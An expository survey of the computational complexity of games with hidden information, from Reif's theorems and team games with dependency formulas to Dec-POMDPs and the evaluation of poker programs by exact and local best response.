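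Ruling out randomisation can make the problem harder. Hansen and colleagues report a proof by Blair and others that finding the best pure strategy is NP-hard when the tree has chance moves, even if both players have perfect recall. Hansen and colleagues solve the problem in linear time when the tree has no chance moves, because a pure strategy and a pure reply then produce a single path through it. With perfect recall, player 2 never meets the same information set twice on that path. Player 2 can therefore commit to its moves in advance, and gains nothing from seeing what player 1 has hidden.

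This argument fails when the game involves chance, as the betting game shows. Always betting guarantees player 1 an average of 0, but it would guarantee only $-1/2$ if player 2 could see the card.

Pure strategies are useful in practice despite their lower guarantees. Li and colleagues point out that pure strategies are easier to verify and interpret, and that a security policy that rarely changes looks like a pure strategy to an attacker anyway.

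### Short rules and a limited number of moves

The same linear program gives an upper bound for succinct games. Suppose the rules have length $n$ and every play has length polynomial in $n$, as in the "polynomially definable" games of Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor's *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (1995). The tree then has at most $2^{p(n)}$ positions for some polynomial $p$. A computer can write out the tree, build the linear program and solve it in time $(2^{p(n)})^c = 2^{c\,p(n)}$ for some constant $c$. Deciding whether player 1 can guarantee an expected payoff of at least $m$ is therefore in EXP if both players have perfect recall and may randomise.

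For pure strategies, guessing a full table and checking it gave a bound of NEXP. There are more randomised strategies, but the computer can search them more efficiently because their sequence weights vary continuously and obey linear constraints. The memory-saving search for the formula game doesn't work here because player 1's best choices in different branches depend on each other.

The EXP bound cannot be improved much in general. *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games* considers games in which each player secretly picks a number, and a circuit computes the payoff from the two numbers. Computing the exact value is EXP-hard even though each player makes only one hidden choice. Games with more rounds, played before a referee, can decide exactly the problems in EXP.

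An approximate value for the one-choice game is much easier to find. The same paper gives a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that finds one with the help of a solver for NP problems. One reason to expect this is that a nearly optimal strategy can be short. Suppose each player has $2^{100}$ options and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A player draws $k$ options at random from an optimal mixture and plays each equally often. By a standard bound on averages, the chance that this does worse than the optimal mixture by more than $0.1$ against a particular reply is at most $e^{-0.02k}$. If $k = 3{,}466$, these chances add up to less than 1 over all $2^{100}$ replies, so some list of 3,466 options is at most $0.1$ worse than the optimal mixture against every reply. At 100 bits per option, that list takes about 350,000 bits.

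This does not extend to games with many rounds, where even a single pure strategy may be exponentially long. Approximation can be PSPACE-hard in these games even without hidden information, as in the formula game against a random opponent.

Deciding whether player 1 can win for certain in a succinct game of polynomial length is PSPACE-complete with or without hidden information. A depth-first search can look for a move after which player 1 can still win whatever observation comes next. At the end of each record of observations and moves, it checks that player 1 has won every play consistent with that record. The search needs only polynomial memory, and the problem is PSPACE-hard even without hidden information because the formula game is a special case. *The complexity of Scotland Yard* (Sevenster, 2006) gives the same result for a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive whose position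 they usually cannot see. On boards of general size, the game is PSPACE-complete whether the fugitive is hidden or visible.

Hiding information does matter if the input lists the positions. Chatterjee and Doyen, in *The Complexity of Partial-Observation Parity Games*, prove this with a variant of the formula game in which the universal player secretly chooses one clause to monitor. The existential player wins if that clause comes out true. For the false statement

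$$\exists z\, \forall y\; (y \lor z) \land (\lnot y \lor \lnot z),$$

the game has only seven positions: one for each pairing of a clause with a variable, a start and two end points. An existential player who could see the chosen clause would win by setting $z$ true for the first clause and false for the second. Without that information, either value of $z$ might be wrong. If $z$ is true, the universal player may be monitoring the second clause and can make it false by setting $y$ true. If $z$ is false, the first clause is open to the same attack.

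For a formula with 100 clauses and 50 variables, the graph has 5,003 positions. If the clause is visible, a computer can solve the game in time linear in the size of the graph. Keeping the clause secret forces the existential player to satisfy the whole formula, and the problem becomes PSPACE-complete.

### Reif's theorems on play of unlimited length

Short rules can also describe games in which pieces move back and forth for exponentially many turns or more. These games are EXP-complete in general when players have perfect information. John Reif determined how much harder they become when players hide information, first in *Universal games of incomplete information* (1979) and then in a fuller journal paper, *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (1984). Reif calls a game universal if it is as hard as any reasonable game of its kind.

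The algorithm replaces the original game with a larger one in which nothing is hidden. Each position of the new game records what player 1 can see and the set of all original positions consistent with player 1's observations so far. When the opponent moves, the algorithm lists every position that could result and splits them by what player 1 would then see. When player 1 moves, the algorithm updates the whole set in the same way. Because player 1 must win for certain, the algorithm only has to track which positions are possible, not how likely each one is.

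If the opponent hides 10 bits, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible hidden positions and $2^{1{,}024}$ sets of them. The computer can solve the new game as it would chess, by sweeping repeatedly through the positions and marking wins, but there are now doubly exponentially many positions. Deciding whether player 1 can force a win is therefore in 2EXP. *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information* (Reif and Peterson, 1981) gives a full proof, extends the method to some games with several players, and shows that if player 1 can force a win, doubly exponentially many moves are enough.

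Reif also proved that the general problem is complete for doubly exponential time (2EXP). One way to see why is to have the game simulate an alternating machine with $2^n$ cells of memory, since such machines solve exactly the problems in 2EXP. A game with short rules cannot store that much memory, so the existential player recites the contents, cell by cell, after every step of the machine. The universal player makes its choices for the machine openly but secretly chooses a cell to watch, storing the cell's address in $n$ hidden bits.

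As the recital passes the watched cell and its two neighbours, the universal player secretly records their three symbols. These determine what the watched cell should contain after the machine's next step, and the existential player loses if the next recital gives a different symbol there. Because any cell could be the watched one, the existential player must recite the entire memory correctly to be certain of winning. If it knew which cell was watched, it could lie about all the others. With $n = 10$, ten secret bits are enough to identify the watched cell among 1,024. If each cell holds one bit, the memory has $2^{1{,}024}$ possible contents.

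Since EXP and 2EXP are different, this is a proved increase over the same kind of game with perfect information.

In a blindfold game, player 1 learns nothing from the opponent's moves. A strategy is therefore just a list of moves, as in the corridor, and the computer can guess it one move at a time while storing the current set of possible positions. For 10 hidden bits, that set takes 1,024 bits to write down. Reif proved that blindfold games are complete for exponential space, the class of problems solvable with memory $2^{p(n)}$. Exponential space contains NEXP and lies inside 2EXP, but nobody has proved that it is larger than EXP. The increase in complexity is therefore proved for games where player 1 sees part of what the opponent does, but still conjectural for blindfold games.

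### Peek

Peek, a game in this family, is played with a stack of perforated plates in a box. Each plate belongs to one player and can be in or out. On each turn, a player slides one of their own plates or passes, and a player wins by lining up a hole through the whole stack. Each plate is like a variable with two values, and each line of holes is like a condition on several variables. Demaine lists the ordinary version, where both players see every plate, as EXP-complete.

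A partial barrier hides some of each player's plates from the other and makes the game 2EXP-complete. The game is EXPSPACE-complete if a full barrier hides all of the opponent's plates from one player. In both versions, each player has their own winning condition. Demaine explains in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture that another wall lets each player see only the holes that count for them.

Seeing some plates makes the game harder to analyse than seeing none, because a player's strategy can then depend on a long record of observations, as it did for the partly sighted controller that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied. Partial sight never leaves the player worse off, since they can ignore what they see.

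Peek was designed for these proofs. In the 2014 lecture, Demaine said that nobody had yet proved a similar hardness result for any well-known game in which two players hide information from each other.

### The two conditions on moves

Reif's algorithm is correct only for games that satisfy two axioms. First, a player's move must not change anything hidden from that player. Second, if two unfinished positions look the same to the player whose turn it is, the moves available in them must lead to the same visible results.

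*On Reif's algorithm for games of incomplete information*, a note published online, shows what can go wrong without the second axiom. The opponent first moves secretly to one of two positions, top or bottom, which look the same to player 1. Player 1 has only one move from each. From the top, it leads to a visible position $c_2$, where the opponent is stuck and loses. From the bottom, it leads to a different visible position, $c_3$, from which the opponent can win, so the opponent should go to the bottom.

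The algorithm still reports a win for player 1. It starts with the set {top, bottom}, finds that $c_2$ and $c_3$ are both possible next, and lets player 1 choose $c_2$. In the actual game, the hidden position determines which of the two appears. The example breaks the definition of a game, so this result does not reveal a bug in the algorithm.

Chatterjee and Doyen avoid the difficulty by making every named action available in every position. Player 1 chooses an action, and the algorithm checks every observation that could follow. This gives the right answer in the example because player 1's only action can lead to $c_3$ as well as $c_2$.

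In Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which players cannot see each other's pieces, an unseen piece can make a move illegal, so two positions that look identical to a player can allow different moves. To satisfy the second axiom of Reif's definition, the rules have to count an attempted move as a move and treat the umpire's ruling as a separate step.

### Certain victory and probable victory

Reif's theorems, like those of Reif and Peterson, concern pure strategies that win every possible play. Allowing player 1 to randomise would make no difference. Chatterjee and Doyen observe that player 1 can turn any randomised strategy that always wins into a pure one by choosing in advance one of the moves the randomised strategy might make at each point.

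Both players can hide information in these games, but only the facts hidden from player 1 affect whether player 1 can force a win. A strategy that always wins must beat even an opponent who guesses every hidden fact correctly, so Reif and Peterson can replace all the opponents with a single one who sees everything.

A player who would win 99.9% of the time is still not certain to win, and neither is someone who gets one guess at which side of a hidden coin faces up. Suppose the guesser may keep trying, and the opponent hides the coin again each round. A guesser who tosses another coin to choose each guess will be wrong ten times in a row with probability $1/1{,}024$. This guesser will eventually be right with probability 1, but the win is still not certain because an endless run of wrong guesses remains possible.

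Chatterjee and Doyen compare several standards for games of unlimited length whose positions are listed in the input. The table gives their results for games in which player 1 wants to reach a target position. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, even with unlimited time and memory.

| What player 1 must achieve | Both players see everything | Only player 1's view is limited | Both views are limited |
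|---|---|---|---|
| Certain success | Linear time | EXP-complete | EXP-complete |
| Success with probability 1 | Linear time | EXP-complete | 2EXP-complete |
| Success with probability as close to 1 as desired | Linear time | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Success with at least a given probability | Linear time | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The first row is consistent with Reif's 2EXP result because short rules can describe exponentially many positions, which adds one exponential to the complexity. Unlike in the first row, the complexity in the second row depends on what the opponent can see.

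The undecidable cases arise even without a clever opponent. Chatterjee and Doyen derive them from results about a single player who sees nothing and chooses a list of moves while chance determines their effects. No algorithm can decide in general whether such lists can bring the probability of success arbitrarily close to 1. The player needs to know how likely each position is, not just which positions are possible, and those probabilities can take infinitely many values. A polynomial limit on the number of moves makes the tree finite again, and the linear program can then find the best guaranteed probability in exponential time.

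## Teams whose members cannot share what they know

When two individual players hide information from each other in a game of polynomial length, a linear program finds the best guaranteed probability of winning in exponential time. Deciding whether one of them can win for certain takes only polynomial memory. Player 1 can also be a team of two people who want the same result and may agree on any plan beforehand, but who see different things and cannot talk during play. Deciding whether the team has a plan that wins for certain is NEXP-complete, even if each member answers only one question.

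### A team as one forgetful player

A two-member team can be treated as a single player who makes both members' moves but, when choosing the second member's move, forgets whatever only the first member saw or did. Li and colleagues make this correspondence precise by defining a player as having multi-agent perfect recall if no path through the game tree meets the same information set of that player twice. Such a player can be split into several agents, one for each information set, none of whom forgets anything. Conversely, merging the members of a team always produces a player with multi-agent perfect recall.

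*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde et al., 2024) illustrates the forgetting with a penalty kick. The shooter picks left or right before the whistle and picks again just before kicking, having forgotten the first choice. The shot goes in only if the two choices agree and the goalkeeper covers the other side. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of picking left the first and second time. The shooter scores with probability $(1-p)(1-q)$ if the goalkeeper covers the left and $pq$ if the goalkeeper covers the right. The highest scoring probability the shooter can guarantee is $1/4$, by tossing a fair coin each time.

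Two teammates who each make one of the choices can do better. They toss a single coin before the game and both follow it, so their choices always agree and they score half the time. The forgetful shooter can't do this, because it requires remembering how the coin landed. A goalkeeper who tosses a coin can hold the shooter only to $1/2$, which the shooter achieves by always going left. When the shooter must randomise separately at each choice, the most the shooter can guarantee and the least the goalkeeper can concede therefore differ, so the game has no single value.

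The product $pq$ also rules out the linear program. A player with perfect recall knows the first choice when making the second, so the sequence form can replace $pq$ with one weight. Here the same $q$ must apply whatever the first choice was, so the products stay in the payoff.

None of this affects whether a team can win for certain, since randomising makes no difference there, just as for a single player.

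### Formulas that limit what each answer may depend on

Ordinary quantified formulas cannot describe a team whose members cannot share what they know. In $\forall x_1 \exists y_1 \forall x_2 \exists y_2$, the player who chooses $y_2$ has already seen $x_1$. No order of the quantifiers makes $y_1$ depend on $x_1$ alone and $y_2$ on $x_2$ alone.

Peterson, Reif and Azhar introduced a notation that can, the dependency quantified Boolean formula, and proved in *Lower bounds for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information* (2001) that deciding whether such formulas are true is NEXP-complete. Each existential variable comes with a list of the universal variables it may depend on:

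$$\forall x_1 \cdots \forall x_n\; \exists y_1(D_1) \cdots \exists y_m(D_m)\; \varphi, \qquad D_i \subseteq \{x_1,\dots,x_n\}.$$

The statement is true if there are functions $f_1,\dots,f_m$, each $f_i$ depending only on the variables in $D_i$, that make $\varphi$ true for every setting of the $x$'s. In the corresponding game, the opponent sets the $x$'s, the team sets the $y$'s, and the functions are the team's plan.

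Take

$$\forall x_1 \forall x_2\; \exists y_1(x_1)\; \exists y_2(x_2)\; \big[(y_1 \oplus y_2) = (x_1 \land x_2)\big],$$

where $y_1 \oplus y_2$ is 1 when the two bits differ. The team's answers must differ when both of the opponent's bits are 1 and agree otherwise. Write out the four requirements, one for each setting of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and add up their left-hand sides. Each of the four table entries $f_1(0)$, $f_1(1)$, $f_2(0)$ and $f_2(1)$ occurs twice, so the total is even. The right-hand sides add up to 1, which is odd, so no plan meets all four requirements. If both members always answer 0, they meet three. If $y_2$ could depend on both bits, the team would win every time by setting $y_1 = 0$ and $y_2 = x_1 \land x_2$.

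An ordinary quantified formula is the special case in which every existential variable lists all the universal variables before it. Li and colleagues note that writing out these lists increases a formula's size from $n$ to at most a constant multiple of $n^2$. Evaluating these special formulas is in PSPACE. The extra difficulty of the general case comes entirely from pairs of lists in which neither contains the other.

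Demaine and Heroor (2014), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, find it notable that this game has a single round, in which the opponent sets all the $x$'s and then the team sets all the $y$'s. The ordinary formula game, by contrast, is hard because the players alternate moves many times.

### The graph-colouring game

A graph is 3-colourable if each vertex can be given one of three colours so that no two joined vertices share a colour. Li and colleagues describe a team game that tests for this when the input lists the graph's vertices. The version here uses a graph too large to list.

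A short circuit $E$ takes two numbers $u$ and $v$ of $n$ bits each and outputs 1 if vertices $u$ and $v$ are joined, so it describes a graph with $2^n$ vertices. No vertex is joined to itself. The opponent picks $u$ and $v$, which may be the same vertex. One member of the team sees only $u$ and names a colour, and the other sees only $v$ and names a colour. The team wins if

- the colours agree whenever $u = v$, and
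- the colours differ whenever $E(u,v) = 1$.

If $u$ and $v$ are different vertices with no edge between them, the team wins whatever it says.

The team has a plan that always wins exactly when the graph is 3-colourable. If the graph has a proper 3-colouring, both members can always win by memorising it and naming the colour of the vertex they each see.

Conversely, suppose a plan always wins. It consists of two tables, $f$ for the first member and $g$ for the second. The opponent may show both members the same vertex $u$, so $f(u) = g(u)$ for every $u$. The opponent may also show the first member $u$ and the second member $v$, where $u$ and $v$ are joined, so $f(u) \ne g(v) = f(v)$. Joined vertices therefore have different colours in $f$, so $f$ is a proper colouring.

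Deciding whether a graph is 3-colourable is NP-complete when the input lists the vertices and NEXP-complete when the input is a circuit like $E$. The usual reduction to 3-colouring turns each step of a computation into a small cluster of vertices joined in a fixed pattern. An exponentially long computation gives an exponentially large graph, but the pattern is so regular that a small circuit can compute from two vertex numbers whether those vertices are joined. The colouring game is therefore NEXP-hard.

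The problem is in NEXP because a nondeterministic machine can guess both tables and then check the two rules for every pair $(u,v)$, and both the size of the tables and the checking time are exponential in $n$. For $n = 20$, each table has 1,048,576 entries and there are $2^{40}$ pairs, about a trillion. The game can also be written as a dependency formula, $\forall u\, \forall v\, \exists c(u)\, \exists d(v)\, \varphi$, where $c$ and $d$ are colours written as two bits each and $\varphi$ expresses the rules.

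A graph of four vertices, all joined to one another, illustrates the effect of separating the members. Each member has $3^4 = 81$ possible tables, so the team has 6,561 plans. None of them always wins, because four mutually joined vertices need four colours. With only three colours, the first member must give two vertices, say $a$ and $b$, the same colour. When the second member sees $a$, the answer must match the first member's answer to $a$ and differ from the first member's answer to $b$, which is the same colour, so one of those two cases must fail. The same happens when the second member sees $b$. Every plan therefore fails on at least two of the 16 possible pairs, and an opponent who chooses a pair uniformly at random wins with probability at least 1/8.

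If the second member sees $u$ as well as $v$, the team can win every time on any graph without knowing its edges. The first member always says red, and the second says red if $u = v$ and blue otherwise. The agreement rule no longer forces the second member to commit to a colour for each vertex, so the game no longer tests whether a colouring exists. In the dependency formula, the lists are now $\{u\}$ and $\{u,v\}$. Because one contains the other, the ordinary quantified formula $\forall u\, \exists c\, \forall v\, \exists d$ describes the game. Keeping players' information separate also lets a judge who questions two provers in different rooms, or a debater who cross-examines copies of an opponent, test answers too long to read.

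Checking a plan is far easier than deciding whether a winning one exists. If the team submits its plan as two short programs, a single pair $(u,v)$ on which the plan fails is enough to refute it, and running both programs once verifies the failure. If every winnable colouring game had a winning plan in the form of two short, fast programs, deciding whether the team can win would be in PSPACE, as it is for any game in which only such strategies count. PSPACE would then equal NEXP. Specialists do not believe this, so they expect some graphs to have proper colourings but none that a short, fast program can compute vertex by vertex.

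### Decentralised control

Engineers met the same problem when planning for robots. Two robots pushing a box may have no time to exchange messages at every step, so each must act on its own sensor readings. A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, describes such a team. The input lists the possible states. At each step every agent chooses an action, the actions together determine the probabilities of the next state and a shared reward, and each agent then receives its own observation. An agent's policy maps the sequence of observations it has received to its next action. The question is whether some combination of policies earns an expected total reward of at least $K$ over $T$ steps.

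Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this problem is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents greater than one. Their theorem assumes that the horizon $T$ is smaller than the number of states and that each probability and reward fits in a constant number of bits. With one agent, the problem is the partially observed control problem of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, which is PSPACE-complete. The upper bound uses the limit on $T$ to keep every observation sequence polynomially long, so that a nondeterministic machine can guess the policies as exponentially large tables and evaluate them in exponential time.

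Bernstein and colleagues base the lower bound on tiling, the problem of filling a square grid, whose side may be exponentially long, with tiles from a given set so that neighbouring tiles are compatible. As in the colouring game, chance picks two cells and each agent sees one of them. Each agent then names a tile, and they lose a point if they name different tiles for the same cell or incompatible tiles for neighbouring cells. Their expected loss is zero only if both follow the same correct tiling.

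The input must list every state, and that list would be exponentially long if each state recorded both cells. Chance therefore picks the cells one bit at a time, alternating between them and starting from the least significant bits. The state records only a few facts, such as whether all the bits so far agree. It can also track whether one coordinate is exactly one more than another. If it is, the pairs of bits, read from the right, are zero or more pairs (1,0), then one pair (0,1), then pairs of equal bits. For example, adding 1 to 011 gives 100, and the pairs are (1,0), (1,0) and (0,1). For a grid with 1,024 cells on each side, the choice takes 40 steps, and each agent remembers the 20 bits of its own cell, which the state does not store.

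The problem stays NEXP-complete even if the agents' observations, put together, always reveal the exact state. Bernstein and colleagues first proved this for three or more agents, by adding a third agent who sees everything but has only one action available and so cannot help. They later proved it for two agents.

The problem is easier when a good policy fits in a short table. Suppose each agent fully observes its own local state, its actions affect only that state, and the local states change independently of one another. Only the reward depends on what all the agents do. If the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent cannot learn anything about their current states from its own past, so it can act optimally using only its current local state and the time. A table of these choices has polynomial size and takes polynomial time to evaluate, so the problem is in NP. It remains NP-hard, because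 the colouring game with listed vertices has this form when chance picks $u$ and $v$ independently. Restricting every agent to its latest observation also puts the general problem in NP, though the best policy of that kind may earn less than one with memory.

The problem is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited. Bernstein and colleagues derive this from the single-agent problem, which is undecidable under several measures of long-run reward.

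### Explicit trees and pure strategies

For a graph with 100 vertices, the tree of the colouring game has $100 \times 100 \times 9 = 90{,}000$ leaves. A computer can write it out quickly, but deciding whether the team can always win is NP-hard, because the answer determines whether the graph is 3-colourable. This hardness depends on the team members being unable to share information, since a single player with perfect recall could solve the same tree in polynomial time.

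If the opponent in this game picks the pair of vertices at random, the team can win with probability 1 exactly when the graph is 3-colourable, so finding a team's best response to a fixed opponent is also NP-hard. Checking what a strategy guarantees is therefore difficult when the opponent is a team, because the guarantee depends on that team's best response.

The 2025 classification by Li and colleagues covers all these cases for pure strategies. The problem is to decide whether player 1 has a pure strategy that guarantees an expected payoff of at least $m$. In the table, $\Sigma_2^{\mathrm P}$ is the class of problems solvable by guessing a solution and checking it using a solver for NP problems, and NEXP$^{\mathrm{NP}}$ is its exponential counterpart.

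| Players | Chance moves | Explicit tree | Short rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both see everything | Yes or no | P | PSPACE-complete |
| Player 1 has perfect recall; any opponent | No | P | PSPACE-complete |
| Both have perfect recall; at least one lacks information | Yes | NP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Player 1 is a team; any opponent | No | NP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Player 1 is a team; opponent has perfect recall | Yes | NP-complete | NEXP-complete |
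| Opponent is a team | Yes | $\Sigma_2^{\mathrm P}$-complete | NEXP$^{\mathrm{NP}}$-complete |

Here "any opponent" includes a team, because without chance moves even a team can plan its whole reply to a pure strategy in advance.

The third row shows that NEXP can appear without a team. Li and colleagues again use tiling, this time with a grid of $2^n$ by $2^n$ cells. Chance picks a cell, and player 1 sees it and names a tile. The opponent sees neither and names two neighbouring cells with a tile for each, choosing tiles that clash. Player 1 normally earns 1, but earns only $1/2$ if its cell and tile match one of the opponent's two guesses. (Tiles that break the rules at the border earn 0.)

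If player 1 follows a correct tiling, it would name at most one of the opponent's two clashing tiles, so its expected loss is at most $1/2^{2n+1}$. If its tiling has a clash, the opponent names those two cells and their tiles, and the expected loss is $1/2^{2n}$. For $n = 10$, the difficulty is in deciding whether player 1 can keep its expected loss to 1/2,097,152 or must lose 1/1,048,576. This works because chance moves combine the results of choices in different branches into one expected loss.

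Randomisation removes that difficulty for a single player, because the linear program then applies, but not for a team. A team playing the colouring game gains nothing from randomising, because it can win with probability 1 only if some pure plan always wins.

The expected payoff of forgetful players is a polynomial in their probabilities, as in the penalty kick, and the best probabilities may be irrational. Tewolde and colleagues list the complexity of deciding whether a single player with imperfect recall can reach a target payoff on an explicit tree. The problem is NP-complete if the answer may be off by an exponentially small amount, and $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete if it must be exact. The class $\exists\mathbb{R}$ consists of problems that can be expressed as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains NP and lies inside PSPACE.

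### Play of unlimited length

Short rules can also describe team games that last for exponentially many moves or more. How hard they are to evaluate then depends on how the members' views are related. *Multiple-person alternation* (Peterson and Reif, 1979) extended alternating machines to teams to study such games. In their 1981 report, Reif and Peterson call a game hierarchical if the team's members can be ordered so that each sees everything the next one sees. Members with identical views form a clique and count as one player.

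Hierarchical games are decidable. The algorithm repeats the construction that Reif used for two players, replacing positions with sets of positions that a player cannot tell apart. It begins with the best-informed clique that lacks some of the opponent's information and brings it up to full information. It then treats the next clique in the same way, inside the enlarged game. Each pass can raise the number of positions exponentially. If a position takes $S$ bits and $k$ cliques lack some of the opponent's information, the running time is a tower of $k+1$ exponentials:

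$$\underbrace{2^{2^{\cdot^{\cdot^{2^{O(S)}}}}}}_{k+1\ \text{exponentials}}$$

With $k = 0$, this is the exponential time of games without hidden information, and with $k = 1$, it is Reif's doubly exponential bound. If we ignore the constant and set $S = 3$, the first three towers are $2^3 = 8$, $2^8 = 256$ and $2^{256}$, which is about $10^{77}$.

*Lower bounds for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information* proves that these increases are unavoidable in the worst case. Its complete problems include two team versions of Peek, the game with sliding plates. When no member sees any of the opponent's moves, each clique instead adds one exponential to the memory required, starting from polynomial memory.

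If two members of a team each see something the other does not, there may be no algorithm that can decide the game's outcome. This can happen with only two allies against one opponent, even when the whole board fits in a fixed number of bits. Reif and Peterson add that for every non-hierarchical pattern of viewing rights, there is a game with that pattern whose outcome no algorithm can decide.

Demaine and Heroor sketch a proof that starts from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can solve for every program. In the game, the two allies must recite the complete history of a computation, snapshot by snapshot. Each ally keeps track of two positions in that history, and at every turn the opponent privately tells each one which position to read the next symbol from.

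Neither ally knows which part of the history the other is reciting. When they are at the same place, the game checks that their symbols agree. When one is exactly one snapshot ahead, the game compares the two recitations as they go and checks that the later snapshot follows from the earlier one. A program changes only a few neighbouring symbols at each step, so both checks need only a small, fixed amount of memory. An ally who recites anything false risks failing one of these checks. The team can therefore be certain of winning only by reciting a genuine history that ends, which exists only if the program stops.

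Reif's proof for two players also had one player recite the contents of a memory, but the opponent had to store the address of the cell it was watching, so $n$ hidden bits limited the memory to $2^n$ cells. In the team game, the second ally's recital supplies the symbols for comparison, so no address has to be stored and the memory can be any length. As Demaine and Hearn stress, a Turing machine has an infinite tape, whereas a game's position always fits on a finite board. The allies themselves provide the unlimited storage, since their moves may depend on everything they have been asked.

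Demaine and Heroor knew of no ordinary game that had been proved undecidable. They mentioned a conjecture that Rengo Kriegspiel, a version of Go in which teams play without seeing the board, is undecidable.

### A disputed bound for games of limited length

One published result appears to contradict the NEXP-completeness of team games. Memory $T(n)$ is enough to decide any multiplayer game of incomplete information that lasts at most $T(n)$ moves, according to the abstract of *Decision algorithms for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information* (Peterson, Reif and Azhar, 2002). This would put games of polynomial length in PSPACE. But dependency formulas are games of polynomial length, and the same researchers had proved a year earlier that deciding them is NEXP-complete, so both results can be correct only if PSPACE equals NEXP.

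An unstated assumption of hierarchical information might explain the conflict, since a review of *Decision algorithms for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information* (2002) describes the paper's most important theorem as one about teams whose information is linearly ordered. The 1981 report, an earlier version of the work, does not support this explanation for the time bound, because Reif and Peterson state that bound for any multiplayer game with a limit on the number of moves and on the choices at each move.

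Their proof goes through the team's strategies one by one and checks every play that each strategy allows. It counts the memory needed to store a play but not the memory needed to store the strategy. In the colouring game with $n = 20$, a play takes 40 bits for the vertices and 4 for the colours, while the strategy consists of two tables with more than a million entries each. For an individual player, a depth-first search avoids storing the table by settling one branch at a time. This doesn't work for the team, because the first member's answer to $u$ must be consistent with the second member's answers to every $v$.

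Adding the assumption would not repair the theorem either. Suppose the first member may see both $u$ and $v$, while the second may see only $v$, so their viewing rights are nested. The opponent picks $u$, and the first member names a colour, which the second cannot see. The opponent then picks $v$, and the second member names a colour. The first member's right to see $v$ is useless because that member must answer before the opponent picks $v$. The first answer still depends only on $u$ and the second only on $v$, so this is the colouring game again, which is NEXP-complete.

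Polynomial memory is enough under the stricter condition that each of the team's moves may depend on everything its earlier moves could depend on, because an ordinary quantified formula can then describe the game. The bound also holds for teams that see none of the opponent's moves and play in a fixed order, since their whole plan is a list of at most $T(n)$ moves. As the abstract says, games with a time limit, unlike games of unlimited length, do not become harder with every extra clique. A computer can guess ten exponentially long tables almost as easily as two, so a team of any fixed size stays in NEXP.

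## How strategies are evaluated in poker, bridge and other real games

Poker, Stratego and bridge all involve hidden information, yet computers now beat the best people at several such games. The hardness theorems concern worst cases, so they do not show how difficult a particular game with 52 cards or 80 pieces is. Evaluating a program's strategy is a separate problem, for which researchers compute an exact best response if the game tree is small enough. Otherwise, they search for an opponent that beats the program or rely on matches.

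### An exact best response in limit hold'em

Heads-up limit hold'em is a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Each player holds two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in stages. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes how their program Cepheus came to play the game almost perfectly, a result they first announced in January 2015. The game has $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ information sets, or $1.38 \times 10^{13}$ after merging those equivalent by symmetry.

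Cepheus learned by playing against itself with the CFR+ algorithm. For each move at each information set, the program keeps a running total of how much better that move would have done than the program's actual play. It chooses among the moves with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. It resets negative totals to zero, so a move that starts to do well comes back into use at once. The computation took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores, or about 900 core-years.

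Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb), where the big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes. The exploitability of Cepheus is 0.986 mbb. To decide whether that was small enough, Bowling and colleagues imagined someone playing a perfect best response for 12 hours a day over 70 years, at 200 hands an hour, or about 61 million hands in total. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5,000 mbb, so the average over a lifetime has a standard error of about 0.64 mbb. An opponent with a true advantage of 1 mbb would still have roughly a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind.

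The best-response calculations also bound the value of the game. Cepheus wins at least 87.7 mbb per hand on average as the dealer, and loses at most 89.7 as the other player. Half the difference between these figures is Cepheus's average exploitability over the two positions.

An efficient way to compute best responses in this game had existed since 2011, and researchers used it on older programs. Bowling and colleagues also had each of those programs play a million deals against Cepheus, with every deal played twice and the seats swapped to reduce the effect of luck.

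| Program | Exploitability (mbb) | Average loss to Cepheus (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

Hyperborean 2009 lost slightly less to Cepheus than Polaris 2008 did, but a best response would win almost twice as much from Hyperborean as from Polaris. Hyperborean's designers had solved a simplified game in separate fragments, with no guarantee that the fragments would fit together. CFR-BR is about a third as exploitable as Hyperborean 2011, but the match results do not reflect this difference.

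### Local best response in no-limit hold'em

No-limit hold'em lets players choose the size of their bets, which raises the number of decision points to more than $10^{160}$ and makes a full best response infeasible to compute. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, replaced it with local best response, a search that takes little computation.

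The search tracks the probability that the opponent holds each of the 1,326 possible hands, updating it after every action by querying the opponent's program for what it would have done with each hand. It then picks its move by looking one action ahead, assuming that both players will check or call until the end unless the opponent folds at once.

Suppose the search considers betting 10 into a pot of 10. The opponent would fold half of its possible hands, and the search would win 35% of the time against the rest. The bet is worth

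$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5\,(0.35 \times 20 - 0.65 \times 10) = 5.25.$$

If the search wins half the time against all the opponent's hands together, checking is worth 5, so it bets.

Because local best response plays legal poker, its average winnings cannot exceed those of a true best response. Lisý and Bowling ran it for 100,000 hands per test against four programs built for the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the second- and third-placed entries from 2016. The programs' strategies came from solving a much smaller game that treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. All four were exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand, whereas a player who folds every hand loses 750.

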